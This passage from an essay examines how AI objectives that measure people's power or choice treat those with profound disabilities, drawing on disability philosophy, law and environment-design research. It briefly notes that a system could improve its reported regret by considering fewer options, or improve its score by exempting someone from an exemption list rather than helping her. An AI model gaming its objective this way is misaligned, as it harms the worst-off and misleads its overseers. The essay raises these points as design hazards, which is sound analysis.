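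If Ana still counts after her death, with a score of 0, the system gains nothing from her death, but it also has no reason to keep her alive. Scoring death below 0 gives it a reason, and how much else it would give up to keep her alive depends on the rule. Under leximin, Ana's death ranks below every option that keeps her alive, including the one where the AI takes all control. The weighted sum is less extreme and ranks her death below the costly programme for Ben but above the takeover. Even so, her survival adds twice as much to the sum as raising Cora from 1 bit to unlimited power would.

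Keeping dead people in the comparison with a score of 0 is also harder than it sounds, because the 2026 goal-counting formula would not give them that score. In the earlier one-step examples, a patient who gets the wanted outcome 60% of the time scores 0.77 bits, and a person with one certain outcome scores 0.99. If death leaves only one certain outcome, the formula counts the patient's death as a gain in power, so the designer has to set dead people's scores to 0 by hand.

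The same choice arises for whole-life scores. An average over only the years someone lives goes up when an unconscious patient dies sooner. Counting years after death as 0 bits avoids this, and a death then lowers the score more when the person would otherwise have had more power. But the death of someone who would have had no power still doesn't lower the score, so something other than the power score has to account for the value of that person's life.

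### Comparing people with what they could have

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is the largest-complaint rule described earlier, without the square-root weights. It makes the largest regret as small as possible, where a person's regret is the gap in bits between their score and the best score available to them. In the four-person example, the best available scores are 0 for Ana, 0.001 for Ben, 3 for Cora and 4 for Dev.

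| Option | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 0 | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Help Cora | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 3. Run a very costly programme for Ben | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4. The AI takes all control | 0 | 0.001 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Helping Cora wins easily, as it did with complaints.

In other cases, leaving out the square roots changes which option is chosen. Suppose one option leaves Cora with 0 bits and Dev with 9, and the other leaves Cora with 1 and Dev with 7. Cora's regret under the first option is 1 bit and Dev's under the second is 2, so minimax regret picks the first and leaves Cora with no choice. Minimax regret in plain bits is therefore not a worst-off-first objective. If we take square roots of the bits first, Cora's regret is 1 and Dev's is about 0.35, so the rule picks the second option and Cora keeps her 1 bit.

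One might instead measure regret as a share of what each person could have, as NICE does in one of its two measures of severity. The costly programme still comes first. Ben's potential is almost nothing, but he loses 100% of it when the system helps Cora, whereas under the programme Cora loses 83% of hers and Dev loses 50% of his.

### Mazes without an exit

Machine-learning researchers ran into the problem of the hopeless worst case when they tried to train robust agents. In unsupervised environment design, software generates the environments in which an agent trains. To concentrate training on the worst cases, researchers can reward the generator whenever the agent does badly. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that such a generator will tend to build mazes whose goal no agent can reach. The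 agent gets the lowest possible score in these mazes and learns nothing from them.

Their remedy, PAIRED, adds a second agent that works with the generator. Both agents try each maze, and the generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the first agent's. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail. It gets the most reward from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, so it has to find harder ones as the first agent improves.

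The researchers then tested the agents on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. On a maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents given worst-case training and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. On another maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of attempts and the others never did. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the worst-case opponent reduced the robot's reward to zero once the researchers stopped limiting the opponent's strength.

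A person whose power nothing can raise is like an unsolvable maze, and using regret excludes both from the comparison. But wrongly excluding a person is worse than wrongly excluding a maze, which isn't harmed by the mistake, because the person may lose their only chance of a choice.

### When the largest regret can't shrink

Minimizing the largest regret can run into the same problem as the flat minimum, because the largest regret may be impossible to reduce. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes T-shaped mazes in which the goal is on the left or the right and the agent can't see which. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing earns 0 on average, while an agent that knew the goal's location would earn 1. The agent can't reduce this regret of 1. In ordinary mazes the regret is at most 0.9, and the agent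 could learn to remove it. A generator that looks for the largest regret always chooses the T-mazes, so the agent hardly ever practises on ordinary mazes.

In another test, one of 64 levers was correct. The generator could show the agent which one or hide it, and the reward was ten times larger when the answer was hidden. Ordinary regret-based training concentrated on the hidden cases, where no agent can do better than a one-in-64 chance of success. The resulting agent also failed when it could see the answer.

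The researchers' method, ReMiDi, first minimises the largest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour wherever that result depends on it, minimises the largest regret in the remaining environments, and repeats this process. With visible levers, it succeeded every time. On four simulated walking robots, it earned average rewards between 193 and 344, compared with −50 to 126 for the ordinary method. Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain regret that can't shrink, and they acknowledge that such regret hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

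Unavoidable regret would be a major problem for minimax regret when a system divides things among people, because scarcity produces it all the time. On the ward with one eye tracker, worth 3 bits to either of two patients, whoever goes without it has a regret of 3. If Cora is also on the ward, the largest regret is 3 whether or not the system helps her, so minimax regret is again indifferent to her. A lottery for the tracker lowers the two patients' average regret to 1.5, but Cora's regret still doesn't count if it is below 1.5.

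The fix is to compare the largest regrets first, then the second-largest, and so on, as leximin does with scores. The regrets are 3, 2 and 0 if the system doesn't help Cora, and 3, 0 and 0 if it does, so it helps her. ReMiDi does this only partly, because it breaks ties only among environments the agent can tell apart from the worst ones. Beukman and colleagues leave the full version to future work. A designer with a short list of options can sort the regrets for each option and compare them.

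### Is someone badly off who could never have had more?

Under the regret rule, Ana has nothing to complain of. Many people would say that she is the worst-off person in the example and that the rule merely leaves this out. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), the philosopher Jeff McMahan asks a closely related question about people whose cognitive impairment has been severe since around conception. He means people who are almost entirely unresponsive to their surroundings and to others, which doesn't describe many people with Ben's diagnosis.

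McMahan first distinguishes how good a life is from whether the individual is badly off. A contented dog has lower well-being than a typical human adult, yet it may be doing very well for a dog. To call someone unfortunate, we must compare their life with some standard, and the argument is about which standard to use.

Most people seem to use a species norm, comparing an individual's well-being with what the abilities typical of its species make possible. By this norm, a person with a profound impairment is badly off and a dog isn't. McMahan objects by imagining a chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. Brain damage then leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. Surely it has suffered a misfortune, but by the norm for chimpanzees it isn't badly off. And if engineered chimpanzees bred until they were the majority, ordinary chimpanzees would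 become unfortunate by this norm without any change in their own lives.

We could judge whether an individual is unfortunate by comparing their abilities with the best they could have been born with. McMahan objects that some genetic changes would have produced a different individual, so two people with the same impairment could be judged differently depending on its cause. If the comparison includes abilities that future genetic enhancement could provide, then all people and dogs count as unfortunate.

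A third standard is the best abilities the individual has ever had. This explains why it would be terrible if a stroke reduced Bertrand Russell to the mental life of a contented dog. But it implies that a baby whose brain damage stops all further development is not badly off, since the baby never had greater abilities. McMahan therefore settles on native potential, meaning the highest abilities someone has had or was naturally able to develop. Russell and the injured baby are both badly off by this standard because they have fallen far short of their native potential. McMahan concludes that a person impaired since conception has no special claim in justice as someone who is badly off, because that person has not fallen far short. Ordinary beneficence still requires others to take that person's interests seriously.

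Here is how the different standards apply to Ana, if her coma began at 60, and to Ben, if his impairment dates from conception.

| Standard | Is Ana badly off? | Is Ben badly off? |
|---|---|---|
| Present score | Yes | Yes |
| Whole-life score | No | Yes |
| Regret over available options | No | Hardly |
| Species norm | Yes | Yes |
| Best abilities they could have been born with | Yes | Depends on the cause |
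| Best abilities they have had | Yes | No |
| Native potential | Yes | No |

The same sixty years count against Ana under a whole-life score and in her favour under native potential, and no formula will settle that disagreement. Using McMahan's standard directly also brings back the flat minimum. Suppose everyone's native potential is 5 bits. Ana's shortfall is then 5 under every option and nobody else's can be larger, so the largest shortfall is the same whether the AI helps Cora or seizes all control. Regret avoids this only because it measures people against what someone can still do for them.

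McMahan raises several difficulties for native potential and doesn't claim to solve them all. One concerns two infants who will not develop further, one because of an injury and the other because of a condition present from conception. It seems arbitrary to pity only the injured one. McMahan replies that if doctors could raise just one of them to ordinary abilities, repairing the injured brain would seem more important than enlarging the other. Regret gives neither infant priority when both could gain the same amount, which seems a point in its favour.

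A harder difficulty is deciding where a person's potential ends. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that a person born with defective eyes had the potential to see. We say much the same when a drug supplies a chemical that someone's brain lacks. McMahan can't find a principled line between these cases and grafting new brain tissue. A designer who uses regret doesn't need one, because any treatment counts once it is available, whether it works through a drug, a graft or a switch beside the bed.

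Critics have attacked both the comparison with animals and the choice of standard. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, replied in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that the comparison misdescribes people like her daughter, who responds to music and to the people she loves. McMahan had likened giving priority to fellow humans to giving priority to one's own race, but Kittay thinks being human is more like belonging to a family. Shelly Kagan suggested in 2016 that it may matter morally that someone could have been a person with ordinary abilities, which revives the standard based on what an individual could have been born with. Martha Nussbaum uses a species norm as a basis for entitlements.

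Kittay's point about description matters most in practice, because McMahan's conclusion depends on knowing what someone's potential is. People with profound disabilities who learned to control music with a switch had more potential than their diagnosis suggested.

### What a low estimate does

Under a regret rule, a person's claim cannot exceed the system's estimate of what they could have. If the system estimates that Ben could reach at most 0.001 bits, but a set of switches would actually give him 1 bit, his claim is a thousandth of what it should be. Leximin is safer here because Ben has top priority while he is at the floor, so the system always has a reason to look for something that would help him.

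A regret rule can even discourage a system from looking for new options. Suppose the system discovers the switches but can't both provide them and help Cora. Helping Cora is still the best option, because providing the switches would leave her with a regret of 2. But Ben's regret has risen from 0.001 to 1, so the system is now doing a thousand times worse by its own measure, simply because it learned about the switches. If its developers judge it by reported regret, it will score better by considering fewer options.

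PAIRED can make the same kind of mistake, since a maze that the second agent fails to solve looks impossible even if a better agent could solve it. More recent methods often estimate regret without a second agent, and their estimates can be poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on 2,500 layouts of a simulated navigation task. The estimates failed to identify the layouts that the agent solved only some of the time, and they tended to track its success rate instead of true regret. Much of the training therefore went to tasks the agent had already mastered. A system that used such an estimate to choose whom to help would keep helping the people it already knew how to help.

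Their own method scores each layout by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so the score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. This method outperformed the regret-based methods on several tasks, but it gives a score of 0 to any layout the agent has never solved. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that it did poorly in mazes where the agent first has to find a key. They offer a better estimate of regret, but they also set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved, because their estimate might otherwise favour impossible mazes. This shortcut is reasonable when a computer can generate another maze instantly, but applied to patients, it would give no weight to anyone whom no attempt has yet helped.

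Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach. They train simulated vehicles and robots to stay safe under conditions where safety may not be possible. They argue that a success shows a condition is manageable, but a failure may only show that the system isn't good enough yet. If failures are treated as proof that a condition is unmanageable, a weak system will practise only on what it can already do and won't improve.

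To break this cycle, their method deliberately trains on conditions it currently classifies as impossible. In one test, a hopping robot had to avoid falling into a gap between two platforms. Midway through training, a third of the attempts were on the gap, and by the end the robot could stay safe there. The method covered over 50% more of the harder conditions than the best existing method. Coverage dropped significantly when the researchers removed the deliberate training on conditions classified as impossible.

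Their argument needs one change before it applies to people. In their simulations, a single success is proof because the same action always has the same result, but with an unresponsive patient, one "success" may be a false positive.

A designer could also presume that everyone might reach at least 1 bit until good evidence shows otherwise. In the four-person example, Ana and Ben would then each have a regret of 1 when the system helps Cora. The largest regrets would be 1 for helping Cora, 2 for doing nothing, 2.5 for the programme and 4 for taking all control, which is still a sensible order. But any regret of Cora's below 1 bit would not affect the largest regret, so the system must also compare the second- and third-largest regrets.

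But the presumption alone doesn't make the system search, because a regret that is the same under every known option gives no reason to choose one over another. A more direct solution, used by So and colleagues, is to set aside part of the effort in advance. A hospital could reserve some of its therapists' hours for patients whom nothing has helped so far, and keep the AI system from moving those hours elsewhere when it estimates that these patients have low potential.

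## Separate guarantees, and choices made with or through other people

A designer could give people at the floor a guarantee of their own, outside the comparison of power scores, just as a clinic can set aside therapy hours for patients whom nothing has helped without weighing what those hours could do for anyone else. Ana would get nursing and company whatever happened to Cora's score, and the system would apply its worst-off-first rule to everybody else. Alternatively, the designer could keep Ana and Ben in the comparison but count choices they make with support, or that a guardian makes for them, as part of their power. Both ideas come from an argument about whom Rawls's theory of justice leaves out.

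### The people Rawls set aside

In Rawls's theory, the people who choose the principles of justice don't know their own place in society, but they do know that everyone they represent has abilities within the normal range and can take part in social cooperation over a complete life. Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, calls this the fully cooperating assumption. It limits the difference principle to people who cooperate. Rawls made the assumption to get an uncluttered view of what he saw as the main question. He took it as obvious that society has duties to people with the most severe disabilities, but he didn't say whether these were duties of justice.

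Stark points out that Rawls postponed the question of what income and wealth these people should have, although he seems to have thought he was postponing only the question of healthcare. The philosopher Brian Barry found the omission bizarre, because disability is a clear case of undeserved misfortune, and Rawls had designed the difference principle to stop such misfortune from determining how people fare.

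In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Kittay drew attention to the assumption and argued that it also fails the people who look after those who can't cooperate, since their work limits what they can do for themselves. Similarly, if Cora is Ben's sister and a system with a power objective leaves his care to her, she may lose the one reliable choice she has. A designer who guarantees care for Ben therefore has to count how providing it affects the carers' scores.

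Martha Nussbaum's objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) is more general. Silvers and Stein explain in *Disability and the Social Contract* that she thinks contract theories confuse the question of who chooses the principles with that of whom the principles are for. If only people who can bargain choose the principles, even generous provision for everyone else will reflect the bargainers' point of view.

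Wong replies that the bargainers have reasons of their own to include everybody. They all began life as infants, and an accident or dementia could take away their abilities at any time, so they would be irrational to choose principles that stop protecting people in those conditions. This argument works well for infants and dying people. It is less convincing for Ben, because no one who can bargain now will later turn out to have been impaired since birth. Wong answers that any of the bargainers could have been born with such an impairment.

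### A guaranteed minimum

Stark keeps Rawls's assumption for the first choice of principles and drops it at the next stage, where Rawls imagines people writing a constitution. The proposal works like this:

1. People who know that they represent only cooperating citizens choose the difference principle. It settles how those who produce goods together should share them.
2. The people writing the constitution then imagine that they might be unable to cooperate. They guarantee a social minimum for that case and make it as high as the difference principle allows.
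3. Legislators work out the details. If the economy produces too little for adequate care, everyone goes back and reconsiders the principles.

Some of the people whom the constitution protects can't understand or accept a justification. The constitution's authors act as trustees for them.

Stark's proposal covers only adults who would be willing to cooperate but can't at their society's level of technology, even with ramps, interpreters and flexible working hours. Children and old people stay under the ordinary principles because they will cooperate later or have already done so. The separate guarantee therefore applies to Ben, but not to the others at the floor, such as newborns or someone dying at 85.

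This avoids Arrow's problem of medical procedures that impoverish everyone else, since the difference principle limits what society spends on the guarantee. The costly programme for Ben would be rejected because it halves Cora's power. But Ben no longer comes before Cora, as he did under leximin. He gets only what doesn't push the worst-off cooperating people below their fair share. That seems right for a programme that adds 0.001 bits to his power, but it is much harder to accept if the money would pay for a night nurse who stops him from choking.

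Stark answers three objections. The first is that the minimum leaves out healthcare, although a disabled person's basic needs may include physiotherapy or special food. Stark replies that other people's basic needs also overlap with healthcare, as when someone needs strong glasses or has appendicitis, so the problem comes from Rawls's separation of basic needs from healthcare. This is a fair defence of the proposal as an amendment to Rawls, but an AI system that looks after patients can't postpone healthcare.

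The second objection is that Rawls regarded talent as morally arbitrary, so treating contributors differently goes against the spirit of his theory. Stark answers that Rawls also criticised utilitarianism for dividing goods as though nobody had produced them. If contribution and need each give people a claim, a single principle that ignores both would be a poor one. This argument is less relevant to power scores, because Cora's claim to keep her last choice doesn't rest on having helped to produce it.

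The third objection is that people who can't cooperate have no representatives when the basic principles are chosen. Stark replies that someone has to estimate how much a society will produce before deciding how much can go to people who produce nothing, and that every principle remains open to revision. An AI objective may be harder to revise than a theory. A developer who adopts Stark's order of work should therefore set a date, before deploying the system, for reconsidering its objective.

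### What to guarantee when power is out of reach

Stark's minimum covers needs such as food, clothing, shelter, transport and utilities. Ana and Ben need more than that. To tell whether they are getting it, a system needs standards that someone can check, because it can't use bits for this.

| Guarantee | What someone could check |
|---|---|
| Care | Whether staff feed, wash and turn the person on time |
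| Comfort | Whether staff look for signs of pain in people who can't report it, and treat it |
| Relationships | Whether people who know the person visit, and whether the person spends time outside one room |
| Protection | Whether an outsider can visit unannounced and investigate injuries |
| A search for control | When someone last tried a new switch or test, and when the next attempt is due |

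The last row matters because guaranteeing care can lead people to stop looking for ways for a patient to make choices. A patient who is kept clean and comfortable, but is never given an eyelid switch they could have used, has still lost something important.

Protection and relationships support each other. Silvers and Stein warn that special or segregated provision may look respectful but still leave disabled people more exposed to abuse, because other people have less contact with them and may be less likely to see them as fellow humans. A system would create that danger if it met every other standard but did so in a remote, efficient institution.

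The standards should also have an end point, as a duty to assess pain every four hours and treat it does. A standard of "as comfortable as possible" would justify spending without limit, which brings back the bottomless claim. Things will still go wrong for some people whose care meets every standard, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the system may then spend more.

If nobody can raise Ana's power, it is also unclear whether her lack of it is an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised May 2026) describes the disagreement. Some philosophers hold that justice can require only what is feasible. Others think a disadvantage can be unjust even when nobody can remedy it and nobody has acted unjustly. The entry's example is an employer who buys communications software that blind or deaf staff can't use because no accessible version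 exists. Buying it may not be unjust, but failing to work on an accessible version might be. On that view, society may owe Ana research as well as nursing, though a designer would still have to limit the budget.

A guarantee also affects how people see those who receive it. Bannister and Venkatapuram describe how the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities set out to replace an older view of disabled people as objects of charity with a view of them as holders of rights they can claim. A list of care standards for "exempt" people could easily revive the older view. Giving the guarantee to everyone would help, so that Dev would have the same right to pain relief and unannounced inspections if he were in hospital.

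### Who decides that someone is exempt

Removing Ana and Ben from the comparison has a technical benefit. Options would no longer tie at 0 under maximin, and Ana and Ben would no longer dilute the system's choices under the weighted sum rule.

It is also dangerous, because a system that controls the list scores better by exempting Cora than by helping her. Helping her reduces the weighted sum, where lower is better, by 0.375, while exempting her reduces it by 0.5. If the list depends on a cut-off, for example 0.1 bits, the system could also take away nearly all her power and then stop counting her.

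Heitzig and Potham define aggregate power over a set of humans, and someone has to decide who belongs to that set. Their axioms require the system to treat everyone in the set alike but can't protect anyone outside it. Control over membership therefore matters at least as much as the choice between leximin and a weighted sum.

Time limits could make the decision objective, but they can exempt people too soon. Wong describes one approach under which people in a persistent vegetative state lose their claims after a set period, and says most hospitals withdraw treatment from patients who remain unresponsive after thirty days. Michelle Martone, a young woman hit by a car in 1998, began to emerge from that state seven months later, about six months after a thirty-day rule would have exempted her. Her parents had kept looking for treatment as one rehabilitation programme after another discharged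 her for lack of progress. Wong also cites a study in which 43% of patients diagnosed with the condition had been misdiagnosed.

A safer design keeps everyone in the comparison and gives Ana the guarantee as well. This works under leximin and the weighted sum rule because a person whose score really is fixed doesn't affect the ranking. If the doctors are wrong and something can raise Ana's power, the objective will still respond. To apply the guarantee, the system first discards every option that would breach her standards of care, then compares the scores of the rest. The weighted sum still dilutes choices, but Heitzig and Potham's limit on actions that reduce aggregate power deals with the worst of this dilution without a list of exempt people.

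### A threshold that some people cannot reach

Nussbaum rejects separate provision. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she sets every citizen the same goal of getting above a threshold level of each of ten central capabilities, which include health, emotions, practical reason, play and control over one's surroundings. People who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. According to Bannister and Venkatapuram, she leaves each nation to set the exact levels through expertise and democratic debate.

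The hardest case Nussbaum discusses is Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Sesha loves pretty dresses and dances to music in her wheelchair. Silvers and Stein report that Nussbaum thinks Sesha already has a minimum level of the capabilities connected with emotion and play but is unlikely to achieve those involving practical reasoning.

For such cases, Nussbaum allows a surrogate to exercise some opportunities for the person. The surrogate may also supply part of the ability, such as by voting on behalf of someone who can't make a choice. She excludes people who aren't capable of any active striving, such as those in a permanent vegetative state. Ben would qualify, but Ana's claim to equal political entitlements would depend on whether a doctor was right to call her condition permanent.

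A surrogate's vote makes politicians count people like Sesha, and it marks her as a citizen. But if the surrogate would have voted the same way whatever Sesha was like, the vote gives her no influence over the result. Nussbaum is describing what equal respect requires, which a power score doesn't measure, so a designer shouldn't enter the vote as one bit in Sesha's power score.

Silvers and Stein object to the threshold itself. If a life worthy of human dignity requires certain abilities, people who will never have them are open to stigma. People who could gain an ability may also be pressured to do so, even when that means pain or hard work. Silvers and Stein mention deaf people whom others press to get cochlear implants on the grounds that hearing would make them less of a burden. Foltin (2023), in *Reflecting on Some Objections to Nussbaum's Theory of Capability*, also discusses people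 who can't reach the minimum, and reports the complaint that Nussbaum offers no way to settle trade-offs when resources are short.

Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All*, states the difficulty as a dilemma. If someone can't do one of the things on the list, a right to the opportunity to do it is empty, because nobody can have a real opportunity to do what they are unable to do. Society might instead offer a cure, but the offer is insulting if it is made because a life without that ability lacks dignity. Begon objects only to this reason, not to offering the treatment.

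### Control over areas of life

Begon proposes that people should have control over certain central areas of their lives, rather than the ability to do particular things in them. For example, a deaf person may never hear but can still control their sensory experience and how they communicate if they have interpreters, visible signals and schooling in a suitable language. An implant would be one option among several. People who disagree about the best choices in an area of life can still agree that everyone should have a say in it.

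This resembles a power objective, but a count of bits doesn't show which parts of life a person controls. If Ben can choose reliably among eight puddings, he has 3 bits. He also has 3 bits if he can decide whether to have company, whether to go outside and whether someone touches him, since those three choices also give eight combinations. With 64 puddings, he would have 6 bits. Begon's approach would clearly favour the choices about company, going outside and touch. A designer could get the same result by requiring at least one reliable choice in each of several areas before counting extra options in any of them. However, someone would have to draw up the list of areas, and Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid such lists.

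Begon argues that few impairments leave someone with only one option in an area, in reply to the objection that some people's impairments leave them nothing to choose between. Her examples are asexual, autistic, deaf and blind people, most of whom can say what they want. But her reply may also hold for many people with Ben's diagnosis, since adults with profound disabilities have learned to turn music on and off. If Ana is permanently unconscious, the reply doesn't hold for her, and a right to control her surroundings would be as useless to her as a right to practical reasoning.

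### Trustees and Article 12

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis start from the idea that people can be parties to justice through relationships of trust. In a 2005 article that Silvers and Stein cite, they suggest basing the social contract on trust instead of bargaining, so that it accounts for vulnerability and dependence from the beginning. In later work, they compare a trustee to a prosthesis. An artificial leg does some of the work of a leg, but the walker still decides where to go. Similarly, a trustee can do some of a person's thinking without substituting the trustee's own idea of a good life for the person's.

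The comparison with an artificial leg explains what people want from a good helper, and it also shows the risk. Unlike the leg, a trustee has opinions about what the person should choose, and may not notice when those opinions replace the person's own.

International law has moved in a similar direction. Article 12 of the UN disability convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity includes the power to sign a lease, consent to an operation or make a will. States must give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise this capacity. They must also provide safeguards that respect the person's rights, will and preferences, prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence, and include regular review by an independent body.

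The UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article strictly in its first General Comment, in 2014. It told states to replace systems in which a guardian decides for someone with systems that support the person's own decisions. When nobody can work out what a person wants even after significant efforts, the committee says the "best interpretation of will and preferences" has to replace the older standard of the person's best interests.

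Suppose Ben's doctors think a quiet ward is best for him, but he relaxes around people and noise. A guardian who follows the best-interests standard may choose the quiet ward. A guardian who follows the committee's standard asks what Ben's reactions suggest he wants and looks for somewhere livelier.

Some governments do not accept the committee's reading. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow others to decide for a person as a last resort and with safeguards. Canada reserved the right to keep such arrangements. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's strict reading could undermine other rights, including the rights to health and life, when someone in a crisis refuses treatment.

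The standard has two further problems. Will and preferences can conflict, as when a committed vegetarian develops dementia and starts reaching for ham. And for someone with no known wishes and no readable reactions, a "best interpretation" is a guess by the person who makes it. Calling the guess an interpretation of Ben's will may usefully encourage the guardian to keep looking for evidence, but it may also hide the fact that the guardian made the decision.

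The 2025 goal-counting score, which can reward a system for ignoring weak signals, can also reward a guardian for it. Suppose there are eight possible arrangements for Ben's daily life. If his guardian always picks the one that doctors think safest, Ben scores 0. If the guardian tries to interpret his wishes and succeeds with probability p for each arrangement, he scores

log₂ (8p²) = 3 + 2 log₂ p.

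This is below 0 when p is less than about 35%. So ignoring Ben's wishes scores better even when the guardian reads them correctly 25% of the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance.

### Whose 3 bits?

Now suppose the guardian can put any of the eight arrangements into effect. Does Ben have 3 bits, does the guardian, or do both?

Heitzig and Potham's first axiom about capability provides part of the answer. When the system calculates how likely one person is to reach a goal, it averages everyone else's behaviour over the goals they might have. If the guardian does what the guardian wants, each arrangement is equally likely from Ben's point of view and he has no influence over which it will be, so the guardian's options don't count as Ben's.

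But their model of behaviour can include social norms, such as a duty to follow Ben's signals. Suppose Ben can signal which of the eight arrangements he wants, and that he and the guardian are each equally likely to want any of the eight, independently of each other. If the guardian obeys this duty half the time, Ben gets what he wants with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.5625. The table gives both people's scores, counting only this decision.

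| What the guardian follows | Ben, empowerment | Guardian, empowerment | Ben, goal-counting (2025) | Guardian, goal-counting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guardian's own wishes | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Each person's wishes half the time | 0.78 | 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Ben's signals | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Empowerment counts the same choice twice in the bottom row. Ben gets 3 bits because the outcome follows his signals, and the guardian gets 3 because the guardian could ignore those signals. Goal-counting avoids this if the system uses the same prediction of the guardian's behaviour for both people, because the guardian then gives up any control that Ben gains.

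The guardian's −3 should not be judged in isolation, because under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, scores add up across parts of life that don't affect each other. If the weighted sum rule used only the scores for this decision, it would rank the middle row above a guardian who always follows Ben. But a guardian with 10 bits elsewhere has 7 in total when following Ben's signals and 13 when ignoring them. If these arrangements are Ben's only source of power, the weighted sums at ξ = 1 are about 8.0, 0.40 and 0.13 from top to bottom. Lower is better, so the rule now ranks the guardian who always follows Ben first.

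Double counting would do the most harm in a worst-off-first comparison. If a designer credited Ben with all his guardian's options, whoever makes the choice, giving the guardian eight arrangements would raise "Ben's" score from 0 to 3 bits while Cora stayed at 1. Leximin would rank this above helping Cora, and Ben would then lose his priority over her. If Ana also got a guardian with eight options, nobody would be at the floor and maximin would distinguish options again. The scores would no longer show the problem, even though what Ana and Ben can influence would not have changed.

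The numbers also depend on what Ben can signal. If he can make only one two-way choice, his deliberate influence is at most 1 bit, whether the guardian chooses among eight arrangements or eight thousand. A good guardian can increase his influence by asking more questions. For example, three yes/no questions about whether he wants his own room, a garden and other people nearby are enough to pick out one of eight homes.

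If Ben answers each question correctly 70% of the time, he will get all three right only 34% of the time, which gives him a goal-counting score of −0.09. Asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer raises the chance that all three are right to about 73% and the score to about 2.1. This takes 27 questions, and the calculation assumes that his mistakes are independent and that he understands what a garden is. Taking him to see a garden may work better than asking him questions.

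### Reactions, past wishes and future adults

Ben may also reveal what he likes without trying to tell anyone. If his breathing slows when music plays, and his guardian therefore plays more of it, what happens depends on what Ben wants. Goal-counting includes this influence, but empowerment leaves it out if the designer restricts it to deliberate actions. Sen argued in the 1980s that a person's liberty can include getting what they would have chosen even when someone else exercises the control, which supports including it. But Ben can't use his breathing to overrule a guardian who has stopped paying attention, so a designer should record this influence separately from choices he can make on purpose.

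Ana's case is different because she had decades to form and express wishes. If she wrote down before her coma that she wanted to die at home, her guardian can follow that instruction. It is best to count this as power Ana had when she wrote it, like a will that takes effect later. This gives the system a reason to ensure people's instructions are carried out, without treating an unconscious woman as if she were making decisions.

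In *Democracy, Ageing, Disability*, Baccarini and Šušnjar discuss democratic inclusion for people with severe cognitive disabilities together with old people whose abilities have severely declined, because they think the two conditions raise similar problems of justice. An important difference for a guardian is that the old person's past provides evidence that may not exist for someone whose impairment is lifelong, though that evidence can conflict with what the old person seems to want now.

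Parents deciding for a newborn have no past wishes of the child's to follow and little present evidence to go on. In a passage Wong quotes, Rawls says that infants have basic rights, which parents and guardians normally exercise for them. If the parents' options counted as the baby's, a helpless child of rich parents would look powerful. It makes more sense to judge the parents' decisions by the power the child will have later. The system then has a reason to object if parents close off too many of the child's future choices.

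### Checking that a choice is really the person's

Sincere helpers can be completely wrong about whose choice they are reporting. Wong describes Nick Pentzell, a young man whom professionals at first considered profoundly impaired and unable to speak. At 13 he learned facilitated communication, in which a helper typically supports a person's hand or arm at a keyboard, and he later produced college-level papers. Wong takes this as evidence that a diagnosis had hidden his ability.

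The method is not reliable enough to support that conclusion. In the 1990s, researchers tested it by showing the disabled person one picture and the helper another. The typed answers named what the helper had seen, and most helpers did not know they were producing the words. These tests don't settle what Pentzell himself can do, but a designer should ask for the same kind of test before counting messages that depend on a helper.

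The test gives the person and the helper different information, then checks whose information the choice reflects. Staff could let Ben try two activities while his guardian is out of the room. A second person, who doesn't know which activity came first, then watches a video of his reactions and says which he preferred. If the guardian later reads Ben's signals and agrees with that person much more often than chance would predict, the choice probably comes from Ben.

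Agreement between two people who know Ben is weaker evidence, because they may share the same assumptions about what disabled people enjoy. Staff can check for this by also asking a stranger who has read only his file. Suppose two relatives, working separately, choose the same one of eight arrangements 60% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. If the stranger agrees with them just as often, Ben's reactions have added nothing to their agreement.

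Another check is whether the guardian changes Ben's arrangements when his reactions change. A guardian who has kept the same arrangements for two years, although Ben now turns away from the activity he used to like, is not responding to his reactions. The information for this check is easy to collect and doesn't require the guardian's cooperation.

Averages can hide a guardian's self-serving decisions. A guardian who follows Ben's signals on 19 decisions about meals and outings, but not when selling Ben's house to a cousin, has followed them 95% of the time. The system should report separately on decisions from which the guardian gains, and an independent person should review these, as Article 12 requires. Guardians who do nothing also need monitoring, because Ben can lose options if nobody applies for them in time.

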